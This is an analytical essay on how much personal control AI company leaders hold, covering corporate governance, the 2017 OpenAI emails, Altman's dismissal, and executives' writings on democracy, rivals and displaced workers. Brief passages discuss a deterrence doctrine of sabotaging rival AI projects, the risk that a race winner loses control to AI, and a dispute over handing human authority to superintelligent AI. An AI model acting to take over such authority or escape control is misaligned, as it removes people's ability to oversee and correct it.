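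The third premise is plainly true of Meta and xAI. It is less clearly true of Google, because the two founders who can outvote all other shareholders do not run the company day to day. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is an employee, and Demis Hassabis reports to him.

Microsoft and Nvidia are ordinary companies in this respect. Satya Nadella and Huang have great authority because their shareholders are pleased with the results. They are probably more secure than their legal rights alone would make them, since few boards dismiss a chief executive who has made investors rich. Those rights would matter if the results turned bad, because Nadella could then lose his job, whereas Zuckerberg could keep his in the same situation.

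### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's arrangement is the newest and most complicated. Until 2026 its leaders had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. When the company went public in November, it issued one Class F share to a company owned by seven of its founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist.

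This protects the founders' control better than ten-vote shares would, because new shares cannot dilute it. It also hardly depends on how much they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a charitable fund's 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic together. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, and could give away 98 per cent and keep the controlling vote.

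Dario Amodei cannot cast that vote by himself, because any four of the seven founders decide how to use it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Even with the support of his sister Daniela, the company's president, he would need two more founders. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

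A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In principle, directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders objected. The trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, choose their own successors and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because this form leaves directors accountable only to shareholders.

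The trust is a real but narrow check on Amodei. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, its trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can only give advice and choose the people who oversee him. Leaving a seat empty weakens that power. In October 2026, shortly before the share sale, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. The chief executive breaks ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei would have decided the outcome.

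Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust would take over only once enough founders had left. As of October, the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so outsiders could not check every condition under which others might override the trust.

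Anthropic's largest business partners have almost no formal say. Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. This is a good reason to count Anthropic separately from its investors when measuring concentration. The partners could still put pressure on it as suppliers and lenders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the payments and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and may provide another $10 billion on certain conditions. But Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, which should make it harder for any one partner to dictate terms.

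### The 2017 emails

OpenAI's founders argued over personal control years before the company had a product to sell. They had set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared what might happen if Hassabis and Google developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that a non-profit could not raise the billions of dollars they needed for compute, and began negotiating over a profit-making company. Their emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies to it.

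Musk, the main donor, wanted to be chief executive and to own a majority of the shares. In September he proposed to appoint four directors, with three seats going to Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members or perhaps 16.

Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied on 20 September on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that Musk claimed not to want control over AGI but had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. He argued that the founders had started OpenAI to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". In the same email, he told Altman that he did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive,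 and asked how it was connected to Altman's political goals.

Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the non-profit. They did not accept his terms, and he left the board in February 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, under the non-profit's control. Altman became its chief executive.

These emails are good evidence because the founders wrote them in private, although both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the parts that helped them. They show that people close to AI's leaders saw one-man control as a serious danger long before outside critics took up the subject. They also show that a check on such control worked, because Musk had the money but needed Sutskever and Brockman to do the research, and they could refuse. That kind of check is strongest before the founders sign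 anything. Sutskever would have had much less leverage if Musk had already held four of the seven seats.

### Altman's dismissal and return

Six years later, Sutskever helped remove Altman. The non-profit's board still controlled OpenAI, and investors could not vote its directors out. Most of the directors held no shares, and the board's duty was to the organisation's mission of benefiting humanity. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman then resigned. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave almost no details.

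Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and no legal power to reverse Altman's dismissal, which it learned of only minutes before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

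Altman was back by the following Wednesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it backed down within five days. It could not stop the employees who made the company valuable from leaving, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees had financial reasons as well as loyalty to want Altman back, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little that employees could not judge whether the dismissal was justified.

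Critics could fairly cite Altman's return as proof that formal checks on AI executives are weak, but it does not show that he controlled OpenAI. He did not hold a majority of votes, and he got his job back because nearly all the staff and the largest investor wanted him. If they had turned against him, the same threat to leave would have forced him out. His power depended on their support in a way that Zuckerberg's does not.

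### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the new corporation, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

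This formally leaves Altman easier to remove than most founders, but almost the same people sat on both boards at the start, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. If the foundation dismissed him, the staff might also revolt again, as they now own shares in an ordinary company and have even more money at stake.

However, the non-profit has protected OpenAI from a takeover. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, and the board refused. Twitter's directors had much less freedom to refuse when Musk bid for their company in 2022. The law professor Stavros Gadinis explains in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Musk offered far more than their advisers thought Twitter was worth, so the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was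 the wrong person to police public debate.

Musk also sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the restructuring while the case continued, and the lawsuit did not later undo it. OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November 2026, according to ABC News. The two attorneys general were a stronger check on Altman than Musk was, even though Musk was the richest man in the world and owned a competitor. OpenAI needed their agreement, and it kept the non-profit in control to get it.

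### The comparison with Ford and Rockefeller

The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, published in April 2026, takes a sceptical view of how powerful these executives are. It examined 11 waves of technology in America over 150 years, from railways to the internet, and picked the five most important people in each. It then ranked them by their companies' peak revenue, employment and market value, by their personal wealth, and by how firmly they controlled their companies. To compare different periods, it adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or the population.

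Henry Ford came first. His company employed about 0.15 per cent of Americans in 1925, a share equal to about half a million people today. His family owned the whole company after 1919, and in 1917 more than 40 per cent of the cars on American roads were Model Ts. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune worth about 1.5 per cent of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Bezos came fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, mostly because of businesses other than AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all in the bottom half.

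The ranking is a useful corrective, but it probably understates the AI leaders' power. Employment is a poor measure for companies whose products do work that people used to do, since a laboratory with a few thousand staff could affect far more jobs than Ford ever offered. The Economist also acknowledges that its scores for control are subjective, and it compared earlier tycoons at their peak with AI leaders who may still be far from theirs.

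Some of its evidence also went out of date within months. It ranked Amodei low partly because he owned only a small stake in Anthropic, but since November he and six colleagues have had a majority of the votes. It also contrasted OpenAI's losses with the annual profit Ford made ten years after its founding, roughly $1 billion in today's money. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in three months for a company founded in 2021, although adjusted margins leave out some costs.

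The comparison is most convincing on personal control. Ford answered to nobody inside his company, and among the five AI leaders the article names, only Musk and Zuckerberg have close to that much control. Fame is a poor indicator of control. Hassabis is one of the five but has a boss, while the list leaves out Page and Brin, who can outvote every other shareholder at Google.

Personal wealth is not a much better measure of an executive's power over a company. American technology billionaires became about $550 billion richer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but rising share prices gave them no extra votes. Amodei's stake in Anthropic was worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Huang's small stake in Nvidia is worth far more, yet Nvidia's other shareholders can outvote him, while Anthropic's cannot outvote its founders. Wealth can also buy influence outside a company,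 but that is a separate matter. Even Musk, the richest of these billionaires, had to ask Tesla's shareholders to approve the pay package that could make him a trillionaire. He had well under a quarter of the votes, and told investors in October 2025 that he did not feel comfortable building an army of robots at a company that could then oust him.

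## What the executives have written about society and geopolitics

An executive whom nobody in his company can overrule is more worrying if he also thinks people like him should rule. The intent claim is that AI's leaders believe this, believe society owes less to people who no longer produce, and act on both beliefs. Several of them have published enough for readers to check in their own words whether they hold these beliefs. A text can support only part of the claim, so three questions need separate answers: whether the author thinks technical success gives anyone a right to govern, what he would do to rivals, and what he thinks society owes people who can't compete.

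Critics most often quote writers who do not run AI labs. Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen are venture capitalists. Balaji Srinivasan, another investor, was once a partner at Andreessen's firm and chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has started a drone company. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg lead companies that train frontier models. An investor's philosophy is poor evidence of what these four believe, even when the investor has put money into their companies.

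### Whether success gives a right to govern

Thiel comes closest to rejecting democracy. In *The Education of a Libertarian*, a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He complained that the electorate had come to include women and many welfare recipients, two groups that libertarians found hard to win over. He proposed escaping from politics into cyberspace, outer space or floating settlements at sea. He later added that he did not want to take anyone's vote away but had little hope that voting would make things better. He showed contempt for majority rule but did not claim that he should govern the majority.

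Peter Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, is mainly advice on building companies. Thiel and Masters compare founders to kings and ask society to be more tolerant of strange and extreme founders because they build what committees can't. They also warn that a founder's greatest danger is believing his own myth.

In *The Network State* (2022), Srinivasan set out a procedure for escape. A founder gathers an online community around a moral cause, the members pool money to buy land in scattered places, and existing countries eventually recognise the result as a state. His definition of a network state includes a "recognized founder". In his theory, members are protected because they chose to join and can leave, so the founder's authority comes from their consent, not from technical success.

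The theory has less to offer people who live nearby and never joined, because they have no membership to cancel if a dispute affects them. Próspera, a private city in Honduras with backers from the same circle, sought almost $11 billion from the country after the Honduran congress repealed the law that had allowed such cities.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) counts authoritarianism among his enemies, attacks experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", and never argues that innovators should govern. But he wants to abolish the precautionary principle, the rule that people should show a technology is safe before they use it widely. He does not consider what should happen if voters want that rule. He demands freedom from government more than the power to govern, but an industry that nobody may regulate has a good deal of power over everyone else.

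Karp wants technology companies to move closer to the state. In their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, Karp and his Palantir colleague Zamiska accuse Silicon Valley's founders of wasting their talent on shopping and social media while treating the United States as a dying empire. They argue that the "engineering elite" has a duty to help defend the country and decide what it stands for. They also say they are firmly committed to liberalism and individual rights.

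A duty to serve differs from a right to rule, but helping to define a nation's values is an unusually large role for a defence contractor. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing *The Technological Republic*, asks what role a partnership between engineers and political leaders "would leave for the rest of us". In Palantir's 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska write that people will forgive a decadent ruling class only if their culture can deliver growth and security. That makes results the test of whether rulers deserve their place, regardless of whether anyone voted for them. But Karp and Zamiska are writing about ruling classes in general, and Karp does not propose engineers as the next one.

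Musk has written no political treatise, and his posts and interviews are easy to quote selectively. In September 2024 he shared an anonymous post proposing a republic run by "high status males", with the comment "Interesting observation". That comment is too slight to count as a political theory. Five months later Musk, who was himself unelected, defended DOGE in the Oval Office with nearly the opposite argument, saying that unelected officials were frustrating the will of voters.

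The other lab leaders reject a right to rule, at least publicly. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide his future. OpenAI never created the board. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks) should be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg promised everyone a powerful AI of their own, but he did not offer to give up any of his 61 per cent of Meta's votes.

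Amodei goes much further than either. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, and disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. In its January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks those who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He says a company could, for example, use its products to "brainwash" its users. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control such companies, and suggests that they publicly promise not to build private stocks of weapons or let one person use large amounts of compute without answering to anyone.

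He also makes largely the same political argument as the critics. He writes that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If AI removes that need, a few very rich people could control policy while everyone else loses the means to resist, and he fears this is "already starting to happen".

Such statements are easy to make, and Amodei ranks companies like his own as the smallest of the four dangers. But his essay also says that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", and he can be judged by that standard. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, but ten months after the essay they took a majority of Anthropic's votes.

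### What may be done to rivals

The two best-known investors disagree about monopoly. Thiel tells founders to seek one, by which he means a product so good that nobody offers a close substitute. He also tells them to consider merging with a rival they can't beat. Andreessen lists monopolies and cartels among his enemies. Neither recommends destroying competitors illegally.

They are harsher about people who want to slow technology down. Andreessen writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but these include "trust and safety" and "risk management", which are job titles at most AI companies. He argues that slowing AI causes deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The four biggest labs have since endorsed the kind of slowdown he condemns, all in a single day in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs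 hit the brakes*.

In one passage of the manifesto, Andreessen adapts a line by Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist poet who later helped write the Fascists' first manifesto. He names Marinetti and Nick Land, a philosopher of neoreaction, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but the list also includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. In Andreessen's version of Marinetti's line, technology makes a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown", so the target is ignorance rather than people. The manifesto also ends by inviting its opponents to become allies. This is fair evidence of what Andreessen reads and admires, but weak evidence that he wants to eliminate anybody.

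Thiel used stronger language in four lectures in San Francisco in 2025. *How the Tech World Turned Evil* (Noah, 2026) reports that he said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel fears that a world government will take power by promising safety from catastrophe. He proposed no action against Thunberg or Yudkowsky, but people who believe an opponent serves the devil can easily use that belief to excuse cruelty.

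On a 2023 podcast, Srinivasan divided San Francisco into Grays, who support technology, and Blues, who are progressives. He proposed that the Grays win over the police with banquets and jobs for officers' relatives, take control of neighbourhoods and push the Blues out. Of these writers, he comes closest to saying that technologists may remove their domestic opponents, though he meant removing them from an area. No such takeover has happened.

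Several authors would, however, use or threaten force against foreign rivals. Karp told investors in February 2025 that Palantir was there partly "to scare enemies and on occasion kill them". He was talking about literal killing, but the enemies are the military adversaries of Palantir's customers, and governments choose the targets. Karp and Zamiska argue that somebody will build AI weapons even if Americans don't, because America's adversaries won't stop for "theatrical debates". Palantir earns money if readers agree. The same summary also says that society has become too gleeful about the demise of its enemies, and calls victory "a moment to pause, not rejoice".

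The most detailed plan for dealing with a rival is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads Meta's AI work. The paper starts from the fear that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all others. It argues that rivals would act before that happened. They would first spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks on it, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Because every country can foresee this, none should dare to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

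The plan justifies violence against whoever gets too far ahead, so China could use it to justify sabotaging an American lab. This is close to the reverse of the intent claim, in which being ahead justifies eliminating others. The three authors do want America to compete hard, by making more chips and drones at home and by keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

Amodei wants democracies to win their contest with autocracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, deny chips to adversaries and use its lead to gain military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until its remaining opponents were better off giving up. In his 2026 essay he compares selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also supports helping democracies' intelligence services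 to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

This is the closest any head of an AI lab comes to the strongest form of the argument, since a technological lead would allow one group of countries to contain and weaken another. But Amodei bases the right to do so on democracy, not innovation. He says the Chinese people would suffer most from an AI-powered dictatorship, and he would ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. His principle also serves his company's interest, because stricter controls on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

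The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own interest, because nobody yet knows how to control such a system and the winner of the race could lose control to it. Amodei would presumably answer that a dictatorship might build it anyway. Who is right depends on whether China can be slowed or persuaded, which neither can settle by reasoning about AI alone.

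The leaders of the other labs hold different views on China. Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* in 2024 that the future would belong either to an AI led by America and its allies or to an authoritarian one, with no third option. The same month, Zuckerberg argued that American companies should release their models openly because keeping them closed would not stop China from getting them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that comparing AI to a race was a mistake.

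### What society owes people who can't compete

Andreessen says that profits are compatible with "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable". A few lines later, he claims that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by ...", because man was meant "to be useful, to be productive, to be proud". This is the sentence critics could most easily use here, because read alone it suggests that an unproductive person has no dignity. But Andreessen thinks hardly anyone will become unproductive.

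That forecast is based on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment however good technology gets. In May 2026 his firm was still disputing predictions of mass job loss, according to Fortune (2026), which contrasted its position with Anton Korinek's view that AI could make labour "optional for the economy".

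Amodei explains how the principle could fail. If a person can do work worth $10 an hour, but assigning and checking it costs an AI system's owner $11, the trade is not worth making, whatever each side is relatively good at. Such cases could become common if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people. In his manifesto, Andreessen is confident about jobs but does not say what society would then owe the people left without work, which is a serious gap.

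A passage in Amodei's essay could also be misused. He expects AI to overtake the least able people first, and worries that those of "lower intellectual ability" could form an "underclass". This resembles the division between talented and untalented people that Danielle Allen attributes to neoreaction. But Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He supports heavier taxes on the rich, suggests that companies could pay staff who no longer produce anything of economic value, and wants people to stop measuring their worth by what they produce. An obvious objection is that he is building the technology he expects to have these effects.

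Altman took a similar position in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero and that most people would be worse off unless policy changed, so he proposed taxing companies and land to pay every adult. OpenAI returned to the subject in a policy paper in 2026. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* took the paper seriously but warned readers to suspect self-interest in anything a large technology company proposes. Zuckerberg objected to such schemes in his 2025 letter, criticising unnamed competitors who would automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole". His alternative, giving everyone an AI, would not by itself replace the income of people who lost their jobs to it.

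Karp and Zamiska rank cultures instead of individuals, calling some "dysfunctional and regressive" and crediting others with having "produced wonders". That judgement could easily support contempt for whole peoples. At home, though, they want military service to be a universal duty so that everyone shares the risk of war, which is an egalitarian demand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat job losses mainly as a threat to political stability.

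Musk's views are the hardest to classify. He has long predicted a "universal high income" in a world where nobody needs to work. Yet in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that empathy was "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization". In the same conversation he said people should care about others, and that he objected to compassion that harmed civilisation as a whole. The remark matters more because Musk was then helping to close USAID, America's foreign aid agency, which he had called a criminal organisation, adding that it was "time for it to die". Many of the people who depended on its food and medicine were among the poorest in the world. Musk's stated reasons were fraud and waste, not that these people were useless. Even so, his role in closing USAID remains the clearest case of an AI leader acting in a way that fits the harsher reading of his words.

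Some of these men also speculate about what might replace humanity. Leo XIV warns that this kind of thinking could make people accept that some lives matter less. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in 2025 whether he wanted the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated before saying yes. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Musk recently repeated his view that people will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence. Musk has paid for research on connecting brains to computers in the hope of avoiding the outcome he predicts.

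### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In an Axios article published on 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. In their view, once a system is plainly better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they argue people should use more once the evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. A company slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

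She also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February he said that people would really want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In his 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. He also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

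Rivals had already begun to object publicly without naming the company. Wang wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Mills that belief in a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome the prospect.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He called letting AI govern a terrible idea, but distinguished it from letting AI finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accepted that developers may need to limit AI's role in building new AI, and that Microsoft's AI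 chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him against the slogans of rival executives. Amodei complained that those executives praised human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

Axios stood by the story. A spokesperson said it "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

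The omission matters because those remarks don't all fall on one side of his distinction. Driving a car is a task, but deciding what each person deserves from the economy is government, whoever does it, and Amodei had at least entertained the idea of giving AI that job. Still, he listed it as one possibility among others, and he has argued for democratic oversight repeatedly and at length. Mills's account is better evidence of what some of Amodei's staff believe than of what he believes. Both sides also had commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Altman and Wang had reason to make a competitor look sinister.

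Rule by AI differs from the rule by innovators that the intent claim describes, since in principle it would take power from executives too. In practice the two could turn out similar, because a company that trains an AI chooses much of what the AI values. A society that let Claude allocate its resources would be relying heavily on the judgement of the people who trained Claude.

### What the critics make of these texts

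In *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, published in The Ideas Letter, the technology and politics writer Evgeny Morozov argues that technology leaders turn forecasts into claims to power. He borrows the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's distinction between intellectuals who lay down rules for society and those who merely interpret it. In his account, technology leaders begin as interpreters, announcing what technology will inevitably do. They then tell governments and the public how they must prepare, and so become legislators without standing for election. Their great wealth, reputation for prophecy and ownership of the platforms where people argue make them hard to ignore.

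Morozov gives the example of Altman, who predicts that AI will destroy jobs and proposes a basic income as the answer. Altman has also backed Worldcoin, a company that scans people's irises and could help to distribute the money. In Morozov's other example, Schmidt wrote an article warning that Ukraine was losing the drone war, having started his drone company a few months earlier. Both examples are fair, and neither depends on a secret plan, since a man can sincerely believe a forecast that also enriches him. They therefore support the political claim more than the intent claim.

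Gil Durán, a journalist who used to work for Democratic politicians in California, makes a much stronger charge in his bestseller *The Nerd Reich* (2026). At an event transcribed by Hendrix (2026) in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, he summarized the book as being about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who feel destined to use cryptocurrency and AI to destroy democracy and countries such as the United States. He said he tells much of the story in the billionaires' own words. The description fits Srinivasan, who wants new kinds of state to compete with old ones, and partly fits Thiel. It does not fit Karp, who complains in his book that technologists have abandoned the nation, or Amodei, who wants AI to strengthen democracies.

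Timothy Noah suspects that these men are driven more by greed than by a sense of destiny. He treats Thiel's lectures as class warfare, in which a very rich man presents his economic interest as a religious duty. If Durán is right, these men will pursue their vision even at a loss, but if Noah is right, they will change their philosophy when their interests change, and governments can deter them with ordinary taxes and fines. Zuckerberg's record fits Noah's view better. In 2024 he argued that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

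Defenders can reply that the executives contradict one another too often to share a programme. Srinivasan wants to leave the nation, while Karp wants to serve it. Altman has proposed a basic income, which Andreessen thinks is degrading. Andreessen also says that slowing AI is murder, but the labs have endorsed slowing it. These disagreements are strong evidence against Durán's claim of a single cult. They are less reassuring about any one person, because someone with enough power does not need the others to agree with him.

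A second reply is that several of these writers, Amodei at the greatest length, warn against concentrated power, including their own. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched a company blog at OpenAI, Ball (2026) asked how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights, though he said he spoke only for himself. He had earlier told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reached market values of $50 trillion. Such warnings are only weak evidence that their writers don't want to rule, since a sensible person with bad intentions would publish the same thing.

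Published writing is also weak evidence for or against a plan to abolish democracy. Executives write to recruit staff, win customers and influence laws, and they revise their writing to suit those aims. Anyone with such a plan would also have reason to hide it. The founders' private emails from 2017 are better evidence than any of these manifestos. In them, the founders accuse one another of wanting to be dictators, which at least suggests that none of them considered dictatorship a respectable aim.

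### What technology leaders believe as a group

A few famous authors may not represent their industry. In 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies, and compared them with political donors and the general public. The results, published in 2019, showed that the founders, unlike neoreactionaries, were liberal on social questions and on redistribution, with 82 per cent supporting universal health care even if it raised taxes. Only about 24 per cent wanted a government that provided only defence and police. But they sided with conservatives on regulation, especially of labour.

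In 2021, Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey studied the richest people in technology. Of the top 100, 30 used Twitter. The researchers used software to count words and measure sentiment in 49,790 of their tweets, and compared these with as many tweets by ordinary American users. They also examined statements about philanthropy. The technology elite had a more meritocratic view of the world than ordinary users, but promised to improve the world no more often than other very rich people. Unlike ordinary users, they denied a connection between money and democracy, and the researchers called their attitude to democracy contradictory.

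This is the best quantitative support for the first half of the intent claim, but it is modest. Believing that talent deserves rewards is very different from believing that talented people should rule. Counting words can't reveal irony or show whether a line expresses a private conviction or was written by a publicist, and 30 people is a small group.

In a newer study, from 2023, Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling tracked the political donations of 200,000 employees in 18 industries. Technology workers were more liberal than those in any industry except arts and entertainment, and unusually hostile to the establishment. Morozov notes that only two other industries had a wider gap between workers and their more right-leaning bosses. Technology workers may therefore be able to restrain executives, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they reversed a decision by its board.

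Researchers collected all this evidence before Musk and Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and most of the 2017 founders did not run AI companies. The evidence shows that the industry's leaders were not a bloc opposed to democracy a few years ago, but not how many have changed their minds since.

### How far each author supports the claim

| Author | Does success give a right to govern? | What he would do to rivals | Do unproductive people deserve less? |
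|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel (investor) | Partly: he distrusts majority rule but prefers to escape it | Seek monopoly; compares critics to the Antichrist | Partly: he regrets the influence of welfare recipients' votes |
| Andreessen (investor) | No, but he wants few limits on innovators | Attack their ideas | No, but he has no answer if jobs disappear |
| Srinivasan (investor) | Partly: founders lead those who join | Push progressives out of neighbourhoods | Not a theme |
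| Karp and Zamiska (Palantir) | Partly: engineers should help define the nation's purpose | Help governments deter and kill military enemies | No for individuals, though they rank cultures |
| Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks | No | Threaten sabotage against any state seeking dominance | No |
| Musk (xAI) | Unclear: his remarks conflict | No consistent position | Unclear: he predicts high incomes for all but helped to close USAID |
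| Altman (OpenAI) | No | Keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states | No |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | No | Compete through openness, at least in 2024 | No |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | No | Contain and weaken autocracies | No |

No author's writing fully supports the intent claim. Thiel and Srinivasan provide most of the textual evidence for it, and neither runs an AI lab. The lab leaders' writing fits the claim only in its readiness to use technological superiority against foreign governments, which many elected politicians share. Musk is the exception worth watching, because he has more personal control than Altman or Amodei, has said less that would commit him either way, and is the only one of the four to have held a government post from which he could act on his views.

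## What happens to people whose work AI replaces

AI could badly harm the people whose work it replaces even if no executive wishes them ill. They could lose their jobs. They could lose their bargaining power, so that employers and governments no longer had to offer them anything. Or those in power could deliberately abandon them. Each of these harms can happen without the one listed after it. American pensioners have no jobs, yet politicians hardly dare to cut their benefits, and governments have neglected powerless people for generations without wanting them dead.

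### Jobs so far

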